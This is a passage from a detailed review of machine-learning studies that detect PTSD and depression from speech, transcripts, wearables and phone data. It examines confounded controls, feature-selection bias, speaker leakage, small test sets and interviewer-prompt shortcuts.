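Researchers have studied PTSD far less than depression. Only three of the 68 voice studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed concerned PTSD. The CLPsych competition included Twitter users who had announced a PTSD diagnosis, but most PTSD research uses interviews, watches or phones, usually with small groups. The best-known PTSD result, an AUC of 0.954 from veterans' voices, is well above most figures for depression. This is surprising, because PTSD ought to be harder to identify.

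### What makes PTSD harder

Up to 48% of soldiers with PTSD also have a depressive disorder. If a study compares PTSD patients with healthy people, a model that detects only depression will appear to detect PTSD.

The healthy controls also need to have lived through trauma. Veterans with PTSD differ from civilians who have never been in danger in their experience of war as well as in their illness, and a clinic for veterans wants to know which veterans are ill. The choice of controls can change the results a lot. In *Multimodal imaging based classification of PTSD*, models trained on brain scans from more than 20 sites separated people with PTSD from controls with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.60, depending on the type of scan. The AUC rose to 0.75 when the controls had no history of trauma.

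PTSD also takes many forms. The DSM lists five re-experiencing symptoms, two of avoidance, seven of thinking and mood, and six of arousal. With the minimum of one, one, two and two from these groups, the number of combinations that qualify for a diagnosis is

31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120

Zhu, Sarawgi and colleagues (2025), in *The relation between passively collected data and PTSD*, report 79,794 symptom combinations that qualify for a PTSD diagnosis, but that number applies to the previous edition of the diagnostic manual, DSM-IV. Even a textbook sign such as jumpiness varies between patients. In an experiment described in *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode*, people with PTSD had a stronger startle reflex than controls while imagining their trauma, but those who had lived through several traumas reacted less than those with one, although their PTSD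 was more severe.

### The veterans' voices

Marmar and colleagues dealt with two of these problems by excluding men with current major depression and choosing controls who had also served in a war zone. The study included 52 men who had PTSD according to the CAPS interview and 77 controls. At the chosen cut-off, a model using 18 voice features correctly classified 47 of the men with PTSD and 68 of the controls.

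The main weakness is that the researchers chose those 18 features, out of 40,526, using data from the same 129 men on whom they calculated the AUC. Scoring each man with only the trees that had not trained on him doesn't remove this bias, because his data had already influenced the choice of features.

Suppose that none of the 40,526 features had anything to do with PTSD. In a sample of 129 people, the correlation between a random feature and the diagnosis varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√128 = 0.088. About one value in 40,000 on a bell curve lies more than 4.2 standard deviations from the centre. The best of the noise features would therefore correlate with the diagnosis at about

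4.2 × 0.088 = 0.37

That feature alone would give an AUC of about 0.72. The 18 strongest noise features would have an average correlation of about 0.32 with the diagnosis, and because they are unrelated to one another, each would seem to add new evidence. Adding them up would separate the men with PTSD from those without it in this sample of 129 with an AUC of about 0.98, but in another 129 men the AUC would be about 0.5, no better than chance.

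This calculation is a worst case. Real speech features overlap heavily, so 40,526 of them offer fewer independent opportunities for chance correlations, and a random forest would probably gain less from noise than a simple sum does. But with a tenth as many independent features, the sum still gives an AUC of about 0.96. Some of the signal in the veterans' voices may well be real, since slower and flatter speech is a plausible sign of distress, but an AUC of 0.954 obtained this way is weak evidence for it.

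The recordings came from the CAPS interview, in which an interviewer asks about nightmares, flashbacks and avoidance. Marmar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been more stressful for the men with PTSD, and that the differences might disappear in ordinary conversation. The men with PTSD also had more symptoms to describe, so they probably produced more spurts (separate stretches of speech), which could have affected the results. Nine of the 18 features are the highest or lowest value across all of a man's spurts, and these values tend to become more extreme as the number of spurts grows. Eight of those nine differed significantly between the groups, six of them in the direction that more spurts would produce. The paper reports speaking time only for the whole sample, not for each group, and it ranged from one minute to two hours.

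The other two PTSD studies in the review by Uy and colleagues addressed different questions, so they don't replicate the result. A replication could exist outside the review. One of the two studies found that screening worked better on segments of speech selected by emotion than on whole recordings. The other found substantial differences between men and women in the voice features related to PTSD, so a test built only on men may not work for women.

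*Identification of Veterans With PTSD Based on EEG Features Collected During Sleep* used a safer design. The researchers built a model from the brain waves of the first veterans to enrol and tested it on those who enrolled later. Its AUC on the later group was above 0.80 on each of two nights. Both groups belonged to the same study, but the later group's data were not used to choose the features.

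### Video interviews and transcripts

For *Deep learning-based classification of posttraumatic stress disorder and depression following trauma*, Schultebraucks, Yadav and colleagues (2020) filmed 81 people a month after a life-threatening event brought them to a New York emergency department. Almost a third had been in bicycle accidents. An interviewer asked five open questions about their lives before the event, the event itself, the hospital, their lives since and their hopes for the future, allowing up to three minutes for each. Software extracted 247 features from their faces, voices, words and movements. From these, a small neural network predicted who had scored above the cut-off on the PCL-5, a PTSD questionnaire. A second prediction used a depression questionnaire.

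On the quarter of participants held out for testing, only about 20 people, the AUC was 0.90 for PTSD and 0.86 for depression. If seven of them had PTSD, the 95% confidence interval around 0.90 would run from about 0.73 to 1. Nested cross-validation on the whole sample gave AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88. This procedure is sounder than the one in the veterans' study, but there were still three times as many features as participants, and everyone came from one hospital. Age was the most important predictor of depression because the depressed participants were younger, which might not be true at another hospital.

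Results from words alone are lower. *Interdisciplinary approach to identify language markers for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a French study, reports an AUC of 0.72 for a clinician's blind evaluation of people's language, 0.69 for a simple machine-learning model and 0.64 for a neural network. Words about death, the body and physical sensations were among the markers of PTSD. The paper also cites an average AUC of 0.76 from other researchers' comparisons of the PCL-5 questionnaire with the SCID interview. If these two accepted assessments agree no better than that, a model trained on one and tested against the other is unlikely to do much better.

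*Systematic review of machine learning in PTSD studies for automated diagnosis evaluation* lists other interview studies, with accuracies from 75% to 97.5%. In one, He and colleagues used people's word choices and reached 82% accuracy, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.78. The 97.5% came from a classifier tested on TIMIT, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud for speech recognition research. TIMIT has no psychiatric labels, so that figure probably doesn't measure how well the classifier detects PTSD in patients.

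Video and audio may also help distinguish between patients with PTSD. Meaney (2025), in *Using Digital Phenotypes to Identify Individuals With Alexithymia in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, studied 96 Australian veterans with probable PTSD, 64 of whom also had alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Using one-minute videos in which the veterans described a trauma, a model separated those with alexithymia from the rest with an average AUC of 0.87. Features were selected inside the training folds, which avoids the bias in Marmar's study. However, the model's F1 score was 0.78, lower than the 0.80 that would result from labelling everyone as alexithymic. The AUC also varied a lot between the five test groups, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

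### Watches and phones after trauma

Sensor studies of PTSD include much larger groups, and their results are much weaker. Zhu and colleagues combined 17 studies with 1,847 participants, most of whom had worn a wrist device for a week or two. Eleven features had enough studies to pool, and two were significantly related to PTSD symptoms. People with more symptoms spent more time awake after first falling asleep (a correlation of 0.14) and had less contrast between their active and inactive hours (−0.10). These features account for about 2% and 1% of the variation in symptoms. Total sleep time was almost unrelated to symptoms (0.02).

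The largest single test used data from AURORA, a study that recruited people in American emergency departments within 72 hours of a car crash, assault or other trauma. In *Using Convolutional Variational Autoencoders to Predict Post-Trauma Health Outcomes from Actigraphy Data*, Cakmak, Thigpen and colleagues (2020) analysed four weeks of wrist movement from 1,113 participants. A neural network trained without labels compressed each person's data into eight numbers, and a simple classifier used those numbers to predict questionnaire results at eight weeks.

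| Group to detect | Ill / well | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 559 / 554 | 0.56 |
| Probable PTSD and waking in panic | 149 / 520 | 0.61 |
| Probable PTSD, waking in panic and probable depression | 111 / 494 | 0.61 |
| Same group, with health before the trauma as an extra input | 108 / 479 | 0.64 |

The later rows are easier tests because they leave out people who had some but not all of the problems. Even so, the watch data barely distinguished people who had all three problems from people who had none. A more complex network trained directly on the labels did worse in every comparison.

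Survey questions detect PTSD better than wrist data. *Detection of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder With Rest-Activity Data* (Wislocki, Naderi and colleagues, 2026), a later AURORA analysis, again found an AUC of 0.56 for wrist data alone, but 0.73 after adding surveys about stress and trauma. *Predicting Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Risk* (Wshah, Skalka and Price, 2019) reached 0.85 with seven self-reported items answered on phones in the weeks after a trauma. Both comparisons favour the questions somewhat because the outcome was also self-reported, but a watch isn't much help with screening if it does worse than seven questions.

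AURORA participants with Android phones could also install an app that passively recorded how they typed. In *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, Short, An and colleagues (2026) examined 943 measures of typing and scrolling from 1,072 people. Slower typing went with more pain, mental fatigue and re-experiencing of the trauma, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25. The researchers set aside half the data for validation, but only after using all of it to pick the 50 most promising measures for each symptom. This matters much less than it did for the veterans, because with so many people the best of 943 meaningless measures would correlate at only about 0.10. Correlations with changes in symptoms over time were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.04 for re-experiencing and hyperarousal. Twenty-four of the typing measures were related to pain, so slow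 typing seems to be a general sign of feeling unwell after an injury.

Wislocki and colleagues reported a much higher AUC of 0.83, but in a sample of 33 men with military trauma, eight of whom had PTSD according to a SCID interview. The men wore a wrist sensor for a week and rated their sleep each morning. The model identified five of the eight men with PTSD and wrongly flagged one of the other 25. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.61 to 1.00. The model's most useful input was the men's own rating of how rested they felt.

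This study has the same problem as the veterans study, on a smaller scale. The researchers chose the three best of 18 features using all 33 men, and they acknowledge that this data leak inflates accuracy. In a group this small, the best of 18 noise features would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the diagnosis, and two of the three chosen features had correlations below that. The result also can't be relied on because it changes so much with the PCL-5 threshold. When the researchers replaced the diagnosis with a PCL-5 score of 31 or more, the AUC was 0.84, but with a score of 38 or more it fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance.

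Wearables may be more useful for tracking one person's symptoms over time. In *Detecting short-term post-traumatic stress disorder symptom increases among veterans*, 74 recently discharged veterans wore activity trackers and answered short questionnaires for 87 days. The researchers used the first 14 days as each person's baseline and looked for later rises in symptoms. Their best model had an AUC of 0.89. It found about 64% of the increases, and about two in three of its alerts were correct. The model used both tracker data and daily self-reports, so its AUC does not measure how well the tracker would work alone.

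### A week of location data

People with PTSD often avoid places that remind them of the trauma, so location seems a promising signal. Lekkas and Jacobson (2021), in *Using artificial intelligence and longitudinal location data to differentiate persons*, used a week of phone location data from 185 women with a history of child abuse, 150 of whom had PTSD. They built dozens of features from the time each woman spent away from home and the farthest distance she travelled each day, then combined the predictions of 15 models. The AUC was 0.816, far better than the watch in AURORA. The accuracy was 80.6%, slightly below the 81.1% they would have got by classifying every woman as having PTSD.

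The women came from an earlier German study, *Life within a limited radius* (Friedmann, Santangelo and colleagues, 2020), whose two groups differed widely in mental health. The PTSD group had volunteered for a treatment trial that required signs of emotional instability, and they had three other disorders on average. Two-thirds had a mood disorder and about half had borderline personality disorder. The 35 controls had never had psychotherapy or any of the mental disorders the study screened for. The average home town had about 1.0 million people in the PTSD group and 1.7 million among the controls, and 49% of the PTSD group had jobs, compared with 71% of the controls. A model that uses distance from home could pick up either of these last two differences.

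Friedmann and colleagues also recruited 43 healthy women with no history of trauma. At weekends, both groups of abused women stayed closer to home than these women did. Part of the difference for the PTSD group seemed related to depression and poor physical health. But the healthy abuse survivors still moved in a smaller area after the researchers adjusted for health, jobs and living arrangements. Staying in a small area may therefore reflect the abuse itself, whether or not a woman has PTSD.

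### PTSD or general distress?

The PTSD signal in the location study could partly reflect other disorders. In that study, 67% of the PTSD group had a mood disorder and none of the controls did. A test that detected only mood disorders, but did so perfectly, would therefore separate the two groups with an AUC of (1 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.816 that Lekkas and Jacobson reported. Location data can't detect mood disorders anywhere near perfectly, so depression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the PTSD group had three other disorders per patient, and these could also contribute to the signal.

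Even in the veterans' study, which excluded people with major depression, participants could have milder depressive symptoms. The men with PTSD averaged 12.5 on the BDI-II depression questionnaire and the controls 3.6. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the questionnaire alone would separate the groups with an AUC of about 0.82. So a voice model that detected only low mood could have separated them quite well too.

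Marmar and colleagues checked for this by adding the questionnaire score to their 18 voice features, which raised the AUC only from 0.946 to 0.957. But the score would also add little if the voice features already contained the same information. Better evidence is that each depression symptom was related to at most two of the 18 features. This could be because the features are specific to PTSD, or because many of them were included by chance.

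Schultebraucks and colleagues predicted both PTSD and depression from the same interviews but did not try to distinguish between them, a task they describe as important for later work. They expect facial expression, speech and movement to vary across many disorders rather than be specific to any one.

To settle whether models can tell PTSD from depression, a study would need four groups: people with PTSD only, depression only, both, and neither. All of them should have lived through comparable trauma, because otherwise the model might detect the trauma rather than PTSD. Interviewers would diagnose both disorders with the CAPS and the SCID, and record speech separately from the diagnostic interview, on a topic that doesn't invite people to list their symptoms. The main test would compare PTSD only with depression only, with the two groups matched for overall severity so that the model couldn't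 succeed by detecting who was more unwell. The researchers would have to choose the features before testing the model on people from another site.

To measure an AUC of 0.75 to within about 0.05, the study would need around 180 people in each group, or 720 in all. That is several times the size of the interview studies so far. AURORA enrolled enough people (3,445 at 27 emergency departments), but its watch and typing analyses used questionnaires to measure PTSD and depression, so researchers would still have to do the interviews.

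## How much accuracy survives when the speakers are new to the model?

Speech corpora contain few people but many hours of talk, so researchers usually cut each interview into short clips and train on those. DAIC-WOZ has only 189 speakers, but Yeh and colleagues got 6,545 clips from it. Each clip gets its speaker's label. If researchers then split the clips at random, almost everyone in the test set will also be in the training set. This is called speaker leakage, and it lets a model do well just by recognising a voice and repeating the label it learned for that person.

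### One test set, two training sets

Yeh and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the overlap between training and test speakers. They set aside 38 people and split each person's clips in half. One half, 714 clips in all, was the test set for every model. The first training set contained 5,117 clips from the other 151 people, so every test voice was new to the model. For the second, they replaced 714 of those clips, only 14% of the set, with the 714 unused clips from the test speakers.

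| Model | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Accuracy, new speakers | Familiar speakers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 76.75% | 54.06% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 97.65% | 58.74% | 90.95% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with weighted layers, fine-tuned | 98.31% | 70.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R plus 88 eGeMAPS features, fine-tuned | 66.99% | 58.68% | 4.62% |

The fine-tuned model's 58.74% accuracy is only about four points above the 54.76% a model would get by giving all 714 clips the same label. Another model in the study had exactly the accuracy and F1 that this would produce.

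The last column shows how often the researchers could tell which of the 38 people was speaking. Guessing would be right 2.6% of the time. The models that preserved the speaker's identity gained most from having the same speakers in the training and test data. XLS-R, which hardly distinguished the speakers, gained only eight points.

The familiar clips came from the same interviews as the test clips, so a model could also have recognised the microphone or the room. Yeh and colleagues compare this setting to a clinic that trains on a patient's earlier recordings. But a returning patient may have recovered, and a model that recognises voices would keep giving the old label. That mistake can't show up in DAIC-WOZ, because each person has one interview and one label.

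The researchers also tried adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information about who is speaking. On new speakers, it raised the accuracy of the simpler fine-tuned model from 58.74% to 62.36% but lowered that of the weighted-layer model from 70.31% to 66.57%. With only 38 people in the test, these changes could easily be due to chance. When the same speakers appeared in training and testing, speaker identification fell only to 67.25%, and the simpler model still labelled 94.78% of clips correctly. Removing speaker information is hard because each person has only one label, so nothing in the data separates the sound of depression from the voices of the particular people who were depressed.

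Leakage can also inflate the scores of a much simpler model. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* used a linear classifier on frozen WavLM embeddings. When the same speakers appeared in both the training and test data, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.89 on E-DAIC and from 0.71 to 0.93 on MODMA, a Mandarin corpus. Part of the gain may come from duplicated audio, because the study cut recordings into three-second segments that each overlapped the next by half. Including the test speakers' data when scaling the features, another common mistake, changed F1 by less than 0.001.

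Leakage can also make the model itself worse. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, trained models to estimate PHQ-8 scores on DAIC-WOZ and measured R², the share of the variation in scores that a model explains. R² is zero for a model that always predicts the test group's average and negative for anything less accurate. The audio model's R² was 0.26 on validation clips from people it had trained on and −0.25 on validation clips from new people. They then tested the versions trained with and without leakage on a further group of people new to both. R² was −0.25 with leakage and −0.06 without it.

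The probable reason is that training stopped only when the validation error stopped falling. With leakage, that error kept falling as the model memorised voices, so training went on too long. The version without leakage was barely useful either, missing the true score by 5.00 points on average, compared with 5.15 for always guessing the training group's average.

### How many published results leak?

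Sha and colleagues re-examined the 25 deep-learning studies that Liu and colleagues had reviewed, and judged that 12 had leaked data or were at high risk of it. In eight, they found an overlap between training and evaluation data in the paper or its code. The evidence for the other four is weaker. In two, the error curves for training and validation data matched "suspiciously". In a third, the researchers had cut the audio into 15-second pieces and probably scattered them across the sets. Sha and colleagues included the fourth because the whole paper is about identifying speakers, but its title describes separating depression from speaker identity, which is hardly evidence of leakage.

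The 12 suspect studies report similar results on average to the other 13, with a mean Youden's J of 0.57 compared with 0.56, calculated from the figures that Sha and colleagues list. However, four of the five highest values, all 0.80 or more, come from suspect studies. Leakage may therefore explain many of the highest results without explaining the typical one. Some of the other 13 studies may also have leakage that isn't apparent from their papers.

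Danylenko and Unold checked 66 papers that estimated depression severity on DAIC-WOZ. Six had data leakage, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell, so the leakage rate is between 9% and 33%. In the other review, the eight definite cases make up 32% of the papers.

### A null result in a larger group

Even when a test avoids leakage, the recordings may contain no detectable sign of depression. Sha and colleagues looked for one in Bridge2AI-Voice, the corpus of 833 patients, about 773 of whom had answered the PHQ-9. They trained three standard classifiers on 11 measures of the voice, such as jitter, pitch variation and speaking rate. They also trained an LSTM, a network that reads a recording frame by frame, on MFCCs from a passage that everyone read aloud. They kept the training and test speakers separate and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data, or 20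 for the LSTM.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

None of the models was useful, because predicting that no one was ill would have been right for 87% of people. The 11 measures all had correlations with depression between −0.08 and 0.08. Sha and colleagues report no reliable evidence that audio can reveal mental disorders.

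That conclusion is broader than the test supports, because only 100 people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The 95% confidence interval around the best J therefore runs from about −0.02 to 0.18. This rules out anything like the 0.67 implied by the best published speech results, but not a weak signal.

The models were also basic, with no tuning and only eleven averages as input, compared with the thousands of numbers in a speech embedding. The researchers couldn't compute embeddings because the corpus's owners had released processed features, not the raw sound. Recordings of free conversation were also unavailable, so the main task was reading a set passage, which removes the choice of words and most of the planning that might slow a depressed speaker. A second task, in which people retold a story, gave essentially the same results.

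The choice of participants may matter most, because the project selected its clinic patients for respiratory, voice, neurological or mood disorders, according to the corpus's documentation, *Bridge2AI-Voice*. Many of the people without depression may therefore have hoarse, weak or slow voices for another reason. Physical illness can also raise a PHQ-9 score through tiredness and poor sleep. This makes the test harder than the usual comparison with healthy volunteers, although a hospital would face the same difficulty. The result is good evidence that a few standard voice measures don't identify depression among patients like these, but weak evidence about what a large model could do with free speech.

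### Small test sets and lucky runs

Sha and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour classifier with 50 different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The classifier gives each person the most common label among the five most similar recordings. Its accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. Because this kind of classifier has no random starting values, the whole range came from which people were in the training and test sets.

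A researcher could have reported either figure after a single run, or picked the best result from many runs. Only one of the 25 studies used several seeds. Danylenko and Unold found that 54 of the 66 papers they examined relied on a single run and only 20 reported results on a separate test set.

Accuracy figures can be unreliable even when the test speakers are new to the model. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* developed seven models on one group of Brazilians and tested them on another. It reports peak accuracies of 91.67% for women and 80% for men. But the whole study had only 160 people, so the test groups of women and men were small, and each peak is the best of several results.

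E-DAIC has an official test set, so researchers can't choose one that favors their model. But it has only 56 people, 17 of them depressed, according to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of irrelevant cues in clinical recordings. Suppose a model correctly identifies 11 of the 17 depressed people and 32 of the other 39. Its macro-F1 is 0.73, and identifying one more depressed person would raise it to 0.75. A two-point gain over an earlier paper can therefore result from classifying one more person correctly.

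Ishikawa and Duke tested how well models can be ranked on such a small test set. They built 96 set-ups by combining eight mixtures of audio, video, text and a language model's score with two ways of summarising an interview and six kinds of classifier. They ranked the set-ups by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set, then again on the test set. The best set-up in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the best on the test set came 41st in cross-validation. No set-up was in the top three of both rankings.

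They then drew 4,000 new test groups at random from the same 56 people, so some people appeared several times in a group and others not at all. The official winner came first in only 32.3% of these groups, and its rank typically ranged from 1st to 19th. Even these results favor the winner, because every group came from the people it had already won on.

Chance alone can make the best-scoring set-up look much more accurate than it is. On 56 people, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. If all 96 set-ups were equally accurate, and half of the variance in their scores was shared because the same people are hard for every model, the best one would still score about 10 points above its true accuracy.

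The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70, so the official test can separate good set-ups from poor ones, but it can't show which of the top 20 is best. Ishikawa and Duke don't attribute all of the disagreement between the rankings to chance, because the test interviews also differ from the training interviews.

One remedy is to test everyone, as Ishikawa and Duke did with leave-one-out cross-validation on all 275 people. Their best model combined the transcript with a language model's estimate of the probability of depression. Its macro-F1 was 0.723, compared with 0.41 for labeling everyone not depressed, and they believe it is the highest score under this procedure. The model correctly classified 54 of the 86 depressed people and 155 of the 189 others, a Youden's J of 0.45. Adding audio or video did not consistently help.

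Macro-F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable even on this corpus. The counts in *All I Hear is Noise* imply that 66 of the 275 people were depressed, compared with 86 in the other paper, although both papers describe the same PHQ-8 cut-off.

### The signal that remains

*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark* (Emden, Richter and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test on everyday speech. The researchers collected 3,151 voice diaries from 284 German speakers, 128 of whom had a current or past diagnosis of major depression. An app asked once a week, "How did you feel last week?", and people answered freely for one to three minutes. The models predicted each person's score on the Beck Depression Inventory from about the same time. No one's diaries were in both the training and test data, either when the researchers chose settings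 or when they measured accuracy.

Models that used the transcript were much more accurate than models that used the audio. The best single model used a text embedding of the transcript and had an R² of 0.34, and a combination of two text embeddings reached 0.41. The best audio model had an R² of 0.06, and a WavLM embedding had an R² of about zero. The text model distinguished people with a diagnosis from healthy controls with an AUC of 0.77.

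To check whether these results were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the depression scores 1,000 times and compared the models' real results with those from the shuffled data. Every model passed this permutation test, including audio and timing models whose R² was below zero. The test can show that some relationship exists, but a model can pass it and still predict too poorly to be useful.

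The diary results are less encouraging for following patients over time. Within the diagnosed group alone, the best R² fell to 0.20. The researchers also trained personal models for people with at least ten diaries, to detect rises in a person's score since the previous diary. These models were close to chance for rises of three or five points and only slightly better for rises of seven. The diary question also helped the text models, because someone who has had a bad week can say so.

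That question doesn't arise in a much larger study, *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026), which trained a model on recordings from about 23,700 American adults and tested it on 5,353 others. People talked for about a minute on their own devices about neutral subjects, such as a favourite holiday or sport. The AUC was 0.79, and sensitivity and specificity were both 71% at the cut-off that made them equal. The released model takes only sound, but the researchers trained part of it to imitate a text model's output for the transcript, so it uses words as well as voice.

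To separate voice from words, researchers cloned the voices in 590 test recordings and had every clone read the same passage, first from *Frankenstein* and then from *1984*. The AUC fell from 0.79 on the original recordings to 0.69 for *Frankenstein* and 0.67 for *1984*. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from age and sex, which a cloned voice still reveals and which are both related to depression scores. Part of the drop may come from the cloning itself, since the clones may have lost hesitations in the originals and the model had never trained on synthetic speech.

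The result also calls for caution because the three researchers were the machine-learning team of Kintsugi, a company that developed voice screening, and the labels were self-reports. The model's depression and anxiety scores had a correlation of 0.999, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire scores, so the model measures general distress. The paper reports that no speaker appears in more than one of its three sets, but the sets add up to 686 more people than its stated total. Even if 686 test speakers were also in the training data, and the model got all of them right by recognising them, it would still have been right for about 67% of the rest.

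The company's earlier tool gave similar results. Mazur, Costantino, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, report a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74% in a study of over 14,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The tool returned "uncertain" for 20% of cases. Mazur and colleagues disclose that Kintsugi had full control of the data.

The next table uses a common scale to compare the tests on new speakers. For the diaries, J comes from the reported balanced accuracy of 0.71.

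| Test | People | What the model could use | AUC | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at specialty clinics | about 773 | Eleven voice measures | not reported | 0.08 |
| Cloned voices reading a novel | 590 recordings | Voice | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.24 |
| German voice diaries | 284 | Words | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| E-DAIC, one person held out at a time | 275 | Words and a language model's score | 0.77 | 0.45 |
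| American phone recordings | 5,353 | Voice and words | 0.79 | 0.42 |

The three tests that included people's own words gave similar results, with a J of 0.42 to 0.45, although they used different languages, questions and labels. That is about two-thirds of the 0.67 from the best published speech results. The signal from voice alone looks smaller and less certain, with a J somewhere between zero and about 0.25. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 means that the model scores about a quarter of well people as more depressed than the average depressed person. At an AUC of 0.79, it does so for about one in eight.

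## What do models learn instead of the illness?

Testing on new speakers stops a model from scoring well by recognising voices, the problem that Yeh and colleagues measured. But if the depressed and well people in a dataset were also asked different questions or recorded differently, a model can learn those differences and still score well on new speakers.

### The interviewer's questions

In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, a hidden operator chose each of Ellie's prompts after hearing the participant's last answer, so her prompts contain information about what the participant said. To find out how much, Burdisso and colleagues trained two kinds of model, each once on the participants' words alone and once on Ellie's prompts alone. One was a Longformer, a relative of BERT that handles long documents. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which ignores word order and gives each word its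 own probability of belonging to a depressed person's interview. They trained both on 107 interviews and tested them on 35 others, 12 of them with depressed people.

| Model | Input | Macro-F1 | People classified correctly (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participants' words | 0.72 | 26 |
| Longformer | Ellie's prompts | 0.84 | 30 |
| GCN | Participants' words | 0.85 | 30 |
| GCN | Ellie's prompts | 0.88 | 31 |
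| Both GCNs, flagging a person only if they agree | Both | 0.90 | 32 |

The last column isn't in the paper, but only one set of counts fits the F1 scores it reports for each class.

With the GCN, the advantage of Ellie's prompts over the participants' answers depends on one person, so it is weak evidence that the prompts predict depression better. It is more surprising that the prompts predict depression at all, since Ellie used only 232 different words in the training interviews, compared with 5,858 for the participants. The researchers deliberately exploited the prompts to reach 0.90, the highest score anyone had reported on this corpus from text alone.

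The GCN's word probabilities helped locate the cue. The words that pointed to depression were scattered across the whole interview in the model trained on what participants said, but in the model trained on Ellie's prompts they clustered in one stretch after the halfway mark, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, the same as one trained on all of them, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

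In one interview, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. When they say yes, she asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. The model based its decision on four questions from this part of the interview, but not on the question about the diagnosis itself. This makes sense because Ellie can ask anyone about a diagnosis, but her follow-up questions depend on the answer.

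A model like this seems mostly to find people who already have a diagnosis or have been in therapy. Among the DAIC-WOZ volunteers, people with that history have high PHQ-8 scores often enough that the model appears to detect depression. But screening needs to find people who would answer no when asked about a diagnosis or therapy, and they would never get the follow-up questions.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* extends the comparison to E-DAIC and to the Italian ANDROIDS interviews, whose interviewers were told to say as little as possible. Even so, a Longformer trained only on the ANDROIDS interviewers' words had a macro-F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for one trained on the participants' words. The interviewer-trained model relied on prompts about family, work and how the past week had gone.

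A score of 0.98 from people who hardly speak is suspicious, and the transcription method may partly explain it. ANDROIDS has no transcripts, so the researchers attributed every stretch in which the participant was not speaking to the interviewer and transcribed it with Whisper. They did the same for E-DAIC, and one E-DAIC excerpt in the paper has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!" in the middle of a conversation about coping with emotions. Whisper is known to produce phrases like this from audio with little or no speech, so some of the "interviewer" text may reflect pauses or background noise.

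The GCN in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* scored 0.97 on the ANDROIDS prompts, but a second team got a much lower score with the same kind of model. Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, trained it on interviewers' prompts alone and report an F1 of 0.84 on DAIC-WOZ, 0.59 on ANDROIDS and 0.55 on the Chinese corpus EATD. They attribute the two lower scores to shorter interviews with more generic prompts, which give a model fewer cues than Ellie's questions do. Different transcripts could explain the gap between the two ANDROIDS scores, but neither paper establishes the cause.

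The shortcut doesn't always work on new interviews from the same corpus either. On the official DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer trained on Ellie's prompts scored 0.53 and the one trained on participants' words scored 0.68, the reverse of the earlier order. On the E-DAIC test set, the model trained on prompts scored higher again, 0.56 to 0.40. Labelling everyone healthy would score about 0.4 on either set. These scores are far below the earlier ones partly because the researchers chose each model's settings based on its performance on the development interviews.

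Zhang and Poellabauer also tried to train a model that used both sides of the conversation not to rely on the shortcut. They had a language model sort every prompt into one of seven types, such as open-ended, supportive or specific probing. A network that could use these types freely had an F1 of 0.89 on DAIC-WOZ. Penalising it for keeping information about them lowered this to 0.82, but raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.73 on ANDROIDS and from 0.71 to 0.72 on EATD. These gains are too small to mean much, as ANDROIDS had 116 people and EATD had 162. The drop on DAIC-WOZ is consistent with part of the original score having come from the questions.

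Removing the interviewer's turns can also improve accuracy. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, predicted PHQ-8 totals on E-DAIC after using a diarisation program to remove those turns. When they put the turns back, the average error on the test set rose by about 0.4 to 0.5 points in every version of the model that used the transcript. One possible reason is that Ellie was fully automatic in all the test interviews but had a human operator in some of the training ones, so a pattern learned from the operator's choices would mislead the model. But restoring the turns also reduced accuracy on the development set, which includes both kinds of interview, so they may simply have added irrelevant text.

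### Interview length and silence

Tang and colleagues also found a shortcut unrelated to what anyone says. A network that processes many interviews together needs them to be the same length, so researchers add zeros to the end of the shorter ones. In E-DAIC, participants made between 38 and 190 utterances. Many networks also process the sequence backwards. Unless the program marks where the real speech ends, the backward pass starts with a run of zeros that is longer for shorter interviews.

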